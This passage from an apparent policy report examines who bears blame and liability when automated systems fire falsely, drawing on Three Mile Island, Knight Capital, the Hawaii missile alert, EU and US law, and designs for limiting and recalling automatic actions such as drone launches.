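Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings led operators to think there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. This made the accident much worse. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Before the accident, managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters,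 and workers had been told to cut corners when testing valves.

Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they mishandled a problem they could have fixed. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covered how well the handover worked in practice, so under the rules only the pilots could have failed.

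#### Objections to the crumple zone

Elish acknowledges that the operators in both cases made serious mistakes. Her idea is a warning against stopping the investigation at the nearest person, but it gives no method for dividing blame between that person and the designers. Someone who really was careless could use it as an excuse.

The pattern also has exceptions. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the story came out slowly, after months of inquiry, and partly because the technicians had no way to see the fault.

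She also limits her argument to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. But legal responsibility can also fall on the human operator. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver behind the wheel. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking had been switched off. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

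In any review-first response, a human reviewer may catch mistakes but risks being blamed for the ones that get through. A reviewer who has three seconds and one picture has authority over the alert but little control over the outcome. Before blaming that person, investigators should ask whether anyone could have done the job well under those conditions.

### What "functioned as intended" leaves out

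After a false trigger, suppliers and agencies often say that the system worked as designed. Omnilert and the local superintendent said so after the Kenwood incident, and ZeroEyes denied that its alert about a clarinet was an error. The OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025), which collects press reports on the Kenwood incident, includes a headline in which an official blames human error instead of the detector.

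Under the ordinary rule that Matthias describes, the operator who switched on a machine, rather than its manufacturer, must answer for the result if the machine met its specification. But a detector's specification may be to flag anything that might be a gun. Almost every false trigger then meets the specification, so the manufacturer hardly ever has to answer.

Elish's argument implies that if the software worked and somebody was still hurt, people will conclude that a person failed. At Kenwood, the most visible person to blame was the principal who called for police. But the district's procedure made that mistake more likely by sending her the unreviewed alert.

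The claim that a system "functioned as intended" can be true and useful if it is specific. A supplier could publish the rate of false triggers it intended, the rate it measured, and the name of the official who accepted it. The claim would then refer to a decision that someone has to defend. Without those details, it describes only one component, while the public wants to know whether the whole response was acceptable.

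### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC dealt with this excuse in its case against Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how Knight lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight stopped using one of its trading functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter in that code made it stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

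In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once activated an old function. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and activated the old function again, which turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

People had several chances to stop it:

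- From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. The market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them.
- Senior staff saw huge positions building up after the opening. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits and couldn't stop the orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began making the same mistake.

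Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. The account that collected them had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

#### The rule and the penalty

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that automatically block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Brokers must describe these controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

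Knight's compliance staff had concluded before the accident that the firm met the rule. The SEC found that they had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these "functioned as intended". They hadn't asked what would happen if the software that sent orders went wrong. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011 when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it had fixed that fault without looking for others like it.

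The SEC (2013) announced that Knight, in the first case under the rule, had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC acted against the firm, not the technician who missed a server and could easily have become a moral crumple zone. In its order, the SEC noted that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and that such a check could have prevented the accident.

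#### Why it worked

The market access rule makes a broker responsible in advance for the orders it sends to an exchange, regardless of who wrote the software or which customer started the process. Police drones have a partial equivalent, since US aviation rules hold a qualified pilot responsible for each flight. No comparable national rule makes one organisation responsible for every step of a school weapon alert, from the camera detection to any arrest.

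Investigators also had detailed records of Knight's orders, trades and emails, so they could reconstruct the morning almost minute by minute. Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete and partly wrong, but this didn't protect the firm, because failing to keep an adequate description was itself a violation. In a case like the Los Angeles evacuation alert, a similar record-keeping duty would give a supplier a reason to keep evidence that might count against it.

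The third factor was the SEC's power to investigate, impose a penalty and require Knight to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agree on alternatives. The SEC only had to show that Knight's controls were not "reasonably designed" to manage the risk, not that Knight had foreseen this particular failure. That standard avoids most of the difficulty that Matthias describes.

The case still has limits as a model. Knight's losses punished it more than the penalty did, which was less than 3% of what it had already lost. An agency that sends police to the wrong person doesn't automatically lose money in this way. Knight's trades also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. The sanctions the SEC announced didn't include compensation for them.

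### European law in December 2026

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, and AI that dispatches police, firefighters and ambulances or decides their priority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote a section to these emergency systems.

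The entry probably covers software that transcribes calls and ranks them by urgency, and software that decides which calls get a drone. It probably doesn't cover an earthquake alert, which neither handles a call nor sends a responder. A weapon detector is harder to classify. It seems to fall outside the entry if it only shows a picture to school staff, but if it also sends the police, it starts to look like dispatch software.

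*Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, says that a system's intended purpose decides its risk class. A supplier might therefore try to avoid the rules by selling a dispatch tool as a source of "awareness". The EU AI Act partly addresses this, because a customer who puts software not classed as high-risk to a high-risk use can take on the supplier's duties.

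The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change whether a system is classified as high-risk, but is necessary for compliance. A dispatch system that waits for human review is therefore as much a high-risk system as one that acts first.

#### What human oversight means

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

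The Act doesn't require a person to approve each dispatch. A system that acts before human review could comply if someone can watch it and step in before it does serious harm. If a person reviews each alert but has no time to disagree, it would be hard to call that oversight effective. Courts and regulators have yet to decide how much time is enough.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them to keep those logs for at least six months. The logs would help with gaps caused by missing evidence, but might not help a victim who first learns of the system's role a year later.

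#### The postponement

These duties don't yet apply to emergency dispatch software. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission has drafted guidance on how to report serious incidents, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

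A supplier that lawfully sells one copy of a product before the new date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. According to datalawgy, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. A dispatch product that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for more than two and a half years.

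The exemption could also discourage improvements. A supplier that redesigns its software to reduce false triggers might lose the exemption, while a competitor that leaves its product alone would keep it. Whether this happens will depend on what regulators count as a "significant" change.

#### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers who pays when a defective product causes harm, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

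The directive also helps claimants who lack evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely. A family harmed by a false alert might therefore not have to explain how a neural network produced it.

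A single false trigger doesn't prove that a detector is defective, because courts ask how much safety the public is entitled to expect, and that doesn't include perfection. If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts also consider whether it failed to do so. Both missed emergencies and false triggers can therefore count against the manufacturer.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost private data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but an hour of fear in handcuffs may not qualify. Claims are mainly against the companies that make or import the product. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so someone who blames a police force for using sound software carelessly still has to rely on national law.

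### American law in December 2026

The United States has no single liability law for these systems, and the obstacles to a claim depend on whom the injured person sues. The table lists the main obstacles in simplified form.

| Defendant | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Federal agency, such as USGS | Immunity for policy choices and for many claims about false information |
| Phone company carrying a wireless alert | Immunity under a 2006 law if it follows the alerting rules |
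| City or county | State immunity laws, which vary. In a civil-rights case, the victim must show that a policy or custom caused the violation |
| Police officer | Immunity unless earlier law clearly established that the conduct was unlawful |
| Software supplier | The victim must usually prove carelessness or a defect, and that later human decisions didn't break the chain of causes |

Government immunity has a reasonable purpose. If USGS could be sued over every choice of threshold, its scientists might set thresholds to avoid lawsuits rather than to prevent injuries. But federal immunity for policy choices doesn't normally protect an employee who breaks a specific mandatory rule. A claim over the false Nevada alert would be stronger if USGS had ignored a required safety check than if its software had lacked one. This gives agencies a reason not to write strict rules for themselves.

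Civil-rights suits are the main way to seek accountability when police act on a false alert. Michael Williams spent almost a year in a Chicago jail on a murder charge that relied partly on a ShotSpotter alert, until prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. His 2022 lawsuit against the city also challenged the police's wider reliance on these alerts. Such a suit can hold the officials who chose the policy responsible, so the officer on the scene is less likely to take all the blame.

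Courts judge each stop on its own facts. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a car stop that followed a ShotSpotter alert, but the court also relied on 911 calls and the fact that the car was leaving the scene. Police can therefore use an alert as one reason for a stop, but it is harder to say how much other evidence they need.

Victims of missed emergencies usually have fewer legal options. US courts generally don't recognise a constitutional right to police protection, so someone harmed in an emergency that a detector missed must usually rely on state law or sue the supplier. A student wounded in the Antioch shooting, for example, is suing the supplier Omnilert.

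#### Contracts and federal AI rules

Contracts between agencies and suppliers commonly cap the supplier's damages, often at about a year's fees, and include a disclaimer that the system may not detect every threat. These terms bind the agency but not a student who never signed them. They still affect safety, because a supplier whose losses are capped has less reason to spend money preventing rare, expensive mistakes.

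The White House budget office set rules for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI in April 2025. An AI system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the systems, though senior officials can grant waivers.

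These rules don't bind city police or school districts, which run most of the weapon detectors and drones. They may not cover ShakeAlert either, because they exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. A system that sends earthquake alerts to millions of phones might therefore not count as AI, while a much smaller system that uses a learned model would have to meet every requirement. A system's effect on the public would be a better test of whether the rules should apply than its type of software.

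### What an inquiry can compel

Even when nobody can win compensation, a public inquiry may produce an explanation. One week after the false Nevada alert, Representative Kevin Mullin and four other California Democrats wrote to the director of USGS to ask what had caused the alert and what safeguards ShakeAlert had to check information before alerting the public. Graff reports that the Interior Department, which oversees USGS, replied publicly that the cause was "purely technical" and that experts had dealt with it quickly.

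Like "functioned as intended", that reply avoids the question of responsibility. People had decided how the software should treat bad data and which stations could share a communications link, and a technical cause doesn't show who they were or whether anyone had warned about those decisions. The department was also answering California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had linked the alert to federal budget cuts, so each side had a political interest in its version.

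A letter from five members of Congress has no legal force. Only a committee or the whole chamber can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. The Democrats were then the minority in the House and couldn't issue one by themselves. USGS published its preliminary analysis a month later, but its scientists were already investigating, so the letter may not have been the reason.

Even inquiries that can obtain evidence may be unable to order changes. Maryland's education watchdog obtained the records it needed on Kenwood, but it could only recommend improvements to the school district. Congress's auditors at GAO likewise make recommendations that agencies can decline. In the Knight case, by contrast, the SEC's investigators could obtain the evidence, and the resulting order required the firm to act.

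Separating investigation from enforcement may help people speak more openly, because the investigator can't punish them. In many countries, one body investigates aviation crashes and another enforces the rules. This approach needs both bodies, but in the United States, problems with emergency alerts and weapon detectors often lead to a one-off inquiry with no regulator to follow it up.

### Would strict liability cost lives?

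Strict liability means a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Applying it to every false trigger would make victims' claims much simpler. The main argument against it is that a supplier would pay for its false alerts but receive nothing for the lives it saves, so it would set the threshold for acting too high or leave the market.

The earlier earthquake example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a false alert does 1 unit of harm and a missed earthquake does 100. Let p be the probability that the earthquake is real and s the share of the harm from a missed one that the supplier must pay. Sending the alert costs the supplier less than staying silent if:

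p > 1/(1 + 100s)

| Share of missed-emergency harm the supplier pays (s) | Lowest probability at which alerting is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 0% | Never |

A supplier that pays in full for both false and missed alerts will alert at the 1% level, which is best for the public. If it paid only for false alerts, it would save money by never sending an alert. Raising the threshold leads to more deaths if it makes the system miss more of the damaging earthquakes, as it did in the simulation by Minson and colleagues.

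Suppliers sometimes leave a market over liability. Several manufacturers stopped making childhood vaccines for the United States in the 1980s after a wave of lawsuits. The risk of withdrawal may be greater for a free public service like earthquake alerts, because the provider has no sales revenue to pay claims with.

In the calculation, the distortion comes from making suppliers pay for false triggers but not for failures to prevent damage. Europe's directive reduces it by treating such a failure as possible evidence of a defect. The directive also makes companies pay only for defective products, so a careful supplier with a reasonable error rate shouldn't have to pay for every false trigger.

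Another reply is to separate compensation from blame. In 1986, Congress created a fund that pays people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault, and a small tax on each dose now finances it. A similar fund for false alerts might not cost much. Suppose 1% of the 2,555 false triggers a year in the earlier 7,000-camera example lead to a police response, police confront one person each time, and that person receives $5,000. The annual cost would be about $128,000, or $18 per camera. A school district that couldn't afford this would have reason to doubt that the system was worth its other drawbacks.

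A fund alone would weaken the incentive to prevent mistakes, because a supplier would pay the same whether or not it was careful. Charging more to districts and suppliers with more false dispatches would restore some of that incentive, but it could also tempt them to hide mistakes or raise their thresholds too far.

A third approach, taken in the Knight case, is to punish missing controls instead of mistakes. The market access rule didn't forbid errors, and brokers kept trading automatically after the SEC enforced it. A similar rule for weapon alerts could require a supplier and its customers to show that cancellations reach every recipient, whether or not a false alert has hurt anyone. They could then lower the detection threshold without facing a claim for each extra false trigger, but would still have to answer for a procedure that let armed police be sent to a student after the alert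 was cancelled.

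## Limiting, stopping and undoing an automatic action

Even without making a trigger more accurate, designers can reduce the harm from false triggers by limiting what the first action does, how long it lasts and how often it repeats, and by preparing a way to undo it. Some of these measures have been tested for years in trading rules and earthquake alerts, while others are supported mostly by reasoning.

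### Begin with what is easiest to undo

A staged response starts with a mild action and moves to a harsher one only when more evidence arrives. Under the decision rule, each action has its own threshold, so a doubtful trigger can justify locking a school's doors but not sending armed police.

ShakeAlert's 100 km limit during the first five seconds provides some field evidence, since it spared Sacramento needless alerts in 2023.

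A system that starts with a mild response may fail to escalate in a real disaster, as Google's phone alerts did in Turkey in 2023. Designers have to decide in advance what evidence will trigger a stronger response, and what happens if the person who should supply that evidence doesn't answer.

### Let the action expire

An action with a time limit ends by itself unless a person renews it. The five-minute pause in trading a single share is the best-tested example, because exchanges use it thousands of times a year. By contrast, many data centres in Virginia switched to backup power with no time limit, so much of their demand stayed off the grid for hours.

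An automatic action can expire before the problem that triggered it is fixed. On 24 August 2015, trading in many funds resumed on schedule and then paused again. With physical actions, this can be dangerous. A gas valve that reopens on a timer could feed a fire if the pipe is still broken, so it should stay closed until someone has inspected the pipe. Time limits suit actions that can end safely without an inspection, such as a trading pause or a drone flight.

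Someone who has to click "continue" every few minutes to keep an automatic action running will probably start clicking out of habit and stop checking whether the action is still needed.

### Cap what one trigger can start

A cap stops the system after a set number of actions and makes it wait for a person. If Knight Capital's $2 million limit had been able to block orders, it would have stopped them within about a second at that morning's average trading pace.

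EU rules in force since 2018 require trading firms to have a cap of this kind. The firm's system must switch off a trading strategy after a preset number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight's losses show what can happen without a working cap, but they aren't evidence of how often caps prevent accidents.

A cap can also block a response to a real emergency. Blake (2026), in *CRTC Demands Answers From Bell, Rogers, Telus Over Emergency Alert Spam*, reports that phones across Manitoba received many alerts during a severe summer storm, and that Canada's telecoms regulator has asked the phone companies to explain. A cap would have spared people the repeats if the alerts were copies of one warning, but it could have blocked a warning people needed if some were new ones issued as the storm moved. The software therefore has to count alerts per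 event, so it must recognise when two alerts concern the same event.

### Add a sensor of a different kind

A second sensor helps most when its false alarms have different causes from the first's. Suppose the odds that a bang is a gunshot are 1 to 100, and a microphone's reading has a likelihood ratio of 20. The reading raises the odds to 1 to 5. An independent camera reading with the same ratio raises them to 4 to 1. But if the camera only detects flashes, a firework will trigger both sensors, so the second reading will add little.

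The best-known field case is a false nuclear warning. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack because test data had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radar stations directly, found that they had detected nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes. Fighter aircraft had already taken off, but they could return. Because this is only one success and people did the checking, it doesn't establish how well software would do it.

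Requiring two sensors to agree increases missed emergencies. If each sensor independently detects 90% of real emergencies, both detect only 81% of them. A designer can limit this loss by letting either sensor start a mild action and requiring both for a harsher one.

### Make the stop control work without a connection

An operator can't stop a machine that no longer receives commands. The control station therefore usually sends a regular signal, and if the machine doesn't receive it for a few seconds, it carries out a plan stored on board.

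A drone's automatic return to base after losing contact can also fail. In August 2010, US Navy operators in Maryland lost contact with an unmanned Fire Scout helicopter. A software fault kept it from returning to base, and it entered restricted airspace near Washington before they regained control. Police drones have similar return-home functions, and the obvious way to test one is to cut the link deliberately.

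Stopping a machine can itself be dangerous. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes between cutting the power immediately and using power to bring the machine to a controlled halt. Cutting a drone's power makes it fall. Ordering it to hover drains the battery and may keep it above a crowd, so "stop" should usually mean flying to a landing place chosen beforehand.

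Closing a market can hurt people who have to sell. A fund that owes cash to departing customers may sell bonds or foreign shares instead, spreading the fall to other markets. CME's five-second pause in 2010 was short enough to avoid most of this harm, but a halt that lasts until the next day is long enough to cause it.

### Let it recommend before it acts

In a silent trial, the system records what it would have done while people continue to make the decisions. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial worked this way in the half where dispatchers saw no alerts. A silent trial can test a detector, but it can't show how people will react to it. Dispatchers had to see the alerts in the other half of the Copenhagen trial for it to show that the alerts changed little.

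The trial also needs enough cases. To estimate the share of correct triggers to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a city needs up to about 385 triggers. New York's gunshot detectors produced more than twice that many in June 2023, but the police couldn't determine what had caused most of them. A trial of a system for school shootings may run for several years without a real attack. It can then be used to count false triggers, but it provides almost no evidence about missed emergencies.

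During the trial, people also go without any protection the automatic action would have given them. EU trading rules offer a compromise by requiring firms to limit the orders a new algorithm can place when it first goes live.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday, 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed the message "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." An employee of the state's emergency management agency had sent the false alert, and its distribution was automatic. Phone companies and most broadcasters relayed it within seconds, according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony by a Federal Communications Commission official. Neither the phone nor the broadcast alerting system lets them question a message.

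The employee was responding to a surprise drill. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) reports the FCC investigators' finding that the night supervisor had telephoned the day shift and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included "this is not a drill", a sentence from the script for a real attack. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing shift and wasn't there to supervise.

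Three officers heard the recording. The one at the alerting terminal later wrote that he had heard only that it was not a drill. He chose the live message from a menu that also contained test messages, and the confirmation prompt used the same wording for live alerts and tests. He refused to speak to the FCC, so investigators couldn't fully judge his account.

His own phone sounded a minute later, and the agency quickly realised the mistake. The table combines Wiley's timeline with one from DHS OIG's *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018). That report is an inspector general's review of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the gateway that passes alerts to phones and broadcasters.

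| Time | Event | Minutes since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false | 2 |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel the alert | 5 |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat | 13 |
| 8:26 | Staff call FEMA for advice and leave a message | 19 |
| 8:30 | They reach FEMA and agree on the type of message in 45 seconds | 23 |
| 8:31 | An official begins creating the correction | 24 |
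| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, television and radio | 38 |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped the alert from reaching more people, but it didn't remove the message from phones that already had it or send an all-clear. The radio and television version included the line "We will announce when the threat has ended," so anyone who believed it had reason to take the silence as a sign that they were still in danger.

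DHS OIG found that the state did not need FEMA's authorisation to issue the correction, although the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) said on the day of the alert that it had issued it "after getting authorization" from FEMA. Staff told the inspectors that they knew they didn't need authorisation but wanted advice because the original alert had been so serious. The advice took less than a minute once someone answered, so it explains little of the delay. Seventeen minutes passed between the call to the governor and the first call to FEMA, and another 14 between starting the correction and sending it.

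FCC investigators concluded that the agency's "lack of preparation" was largely responsible for the delay, according to Maui Now. The drill checklist had no step for correcting a false alert, and no correction was ready to send. If one had been ready, staff could probably have sent it at 8:12, when they were already using the alerting software to cancel the alert. Calls from the public also congested the agency's phone lines, and the governor said he couldn't post on Twitter sooner because he didn't know his password.

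Three days later, Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, sent a false missile alert through its app and website and corrected it within about five minutes. This shows that a fast recall was possible, although the comparison isn't exact because NHK controlled its own channels.

### What the United States changed

Hawaii's agency made a correction template, began requiring two officers to approve every alert and test, and asked its software supplier to separate tests more clearly from live alerts. McGinnis said a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, because only one person had misunderstood the drill. The extra check delays the warning in a real attack, though probably only by seconds if the second officer is at the next desk.

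The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, published in April 2018, recommended that officials correct a false alert over the same systems that carried it, as well as by other means. McGinnis had previewed this recommendation. The report also recommended dropping "This is not a drill" from missile tests, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*. The FCC could only encourage state and local agencies to follow these recommendations.

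The FCC (2018) then required broadcasters to report false alerts and run some checks that alerts are authentic and valid. In 2021, under a new defence law, the FCC also enabled FEMA and state, tribal and local governments to report false alerts. These reports help investigators find patterns, but they don't speed up the correction of the next false alert.

FEMA had urged suppliers of alerting software since 2015 to let users preview and cancel messages, but hadn't required it. Officials in Monterey Park, California, once sent a live message instead of a test and found that their software couldn't cancel it. After the inspector general's review, FEMA agreed to require these functions in its agreements with local authorities.

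The latest rules mainly address hacking. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026) requires broadcasters to use strong passwords, install security updates promptly and put their alerting equipment behind a firewall. In a 2023 national test, about 23% of this equipment had outdated software or no longer received regular updates. The FCC has also proposed authenticating every alert before broadcast. These measures would not have stopped the Hawaii alert, because an authorised employee sent it through the proper system.

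WAM's *NCEMA announces handling of unintended malfunction in early warning system* (2026) reports that a technical fault sent incorrect warnings in the United Arab Emirates on 26 June. The authorities apologised and said teams had begun correcting the problem immediately, but gave no times.

### Reaching everyone who received the alert

A correction is harder to deliver than an alert, because people who received the alert may have moved or lost their signal by the time the correction goes out. Phone companies also repeat messages on different schedules. In 2021 they told the FCC that AT&T repeated alerts every 60 seconds, Verizon repeated them once after a minute, and T-Mobile had repeated a test message six times at five-minute intervals on its newer networks.

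Suppose a Verizon customer receives a false alert and then drives into a valley without a signal. If the company sends the correction while she is there and repeats it only once, she will never get it, but the false alert will still be on her phone. *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018) describes an FCC rule that keeps alerts available for 24 hours unless the user deletes them, which helps people reread real warnings but also preserves false ones.

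The FCC now proposes that phone companies keep sending an alert to people who enter the alert area until the emergency ends. A correction to a false alert needs a set time limit instead, because there is no emergency. Twenty-four hours would be sensible, since the false alert can stay on a phone that long.

Ideally, the correction would replace the original alert on the screen. The FCC has proposed giving each alert a universal identification number to help block duplicates, and phones could use the same number to match a correction to its alert. Law360's *Trump Signs Law Updating Wireless Emergency Alert System* reports that a new law will bring satellite networks into the system, so corrections will have to go out over those networks too.

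Delivering a correction isn't always enough, as the cancelled Kenwood alert showed. Officials can ask the 15 people who receive a school weapon alert to confirm that they have read the correction, and telephone anyone who doesn't reply. They can't do this for an alert sent to a million phone users.

### A drone launched by a gunshot alert

The following design combines all six measures. It assumes a drone needs 75 seconds to reach the source of the noise and a reviewer needs 45 seconds to judge the recording. If the drone launches after the review, it arrives after 120 seconds. If it launches at once, it arrives after 75 seconds, and the reviewer can still turn it back 30 seconds before it gets there.

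| Time after the alert | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Checks the weather and recent launches, then sends one drone with its camera recording off | A pilot supervises and can call it back |
| 0–45 seconds | Flies the drone along a route that avoids crowds | A reviewer listens to the recording |
| 45 seconds | Continues only if the reviewer has confirmed gunfire. Otherwise the drone waits short of the scene | **The reviewer must decide** |
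| 75 seconds | Begins recording above the scene | The pilot looks for injured people, weapons or fireworks |
| Every 5 minutes | Sends the drone home unless the pilot extends the flight | The pilot decides whether it is still useful |

A person must decide before the drone records the scene and before a dispatcher sends officers. If the reviewer does not respond within another minute, the drone flies home. Its return could waste time in a real shooting, but a reviewer who confirms late can send it back to the scene.

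The cap allows one automatic launch per neighbourhood every ten minutes and always keeps one drone in reserve. The pilot can override the cap if there are two shootings. On New Year's Eve, when fireworks would use up the allowance immediately, the department should switch to review-first launches.

The drone's camera is the second sensor, and it is better at confirming an emergency than ruling one out. A wounded person in the street is strong evidence of a shooting, but the gunman may have left or gone indoors, so an empty street is much weaker evidence that no shooting happened. If the reviewer heard gunfire, officers should continue to the scene unless the pilot finds a convincing harmless cause.

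If the link fails, the drone flies home at a height the software has reserved for it, so that returning drones don't collide. The pilot radios officers that the video feed is down, since they might otherwise assume someone is still watching.

The pilot recalls the response with a single command, which brings the drone back, marks the incident as false in the dispatch system and replaces the alert on every device that received it. Each officer must acknowledge the change within ten seconds. Otherwise, a dispatcher radios the officer and gives the reason, such as "fireworks, no weapon seen". The department deletes video of bystanders but keeps the sound recording and the log, which investigators would need to find out what caused the false trigger.

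Before automatic launches begin, the software should spend a trial period only recommending them. At ten alerts a day, a trial of 385 alerts would take about 39 days. If reviewers rejected half of the alerts, launching before review would add about five aborted flights a day, each lasting roughly 90 seconds. That is a small drawback compared with the benefit of arriving 45 seconds sooner at the others.

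Several parts of this design are already in use, including launches triggered by gunshot detectors and automatic return after a lost connection. The 45-second decision point and the acknowledged recall are based on reasoning, so a department could test both with staged noises and its own patrol cars before relying on them.
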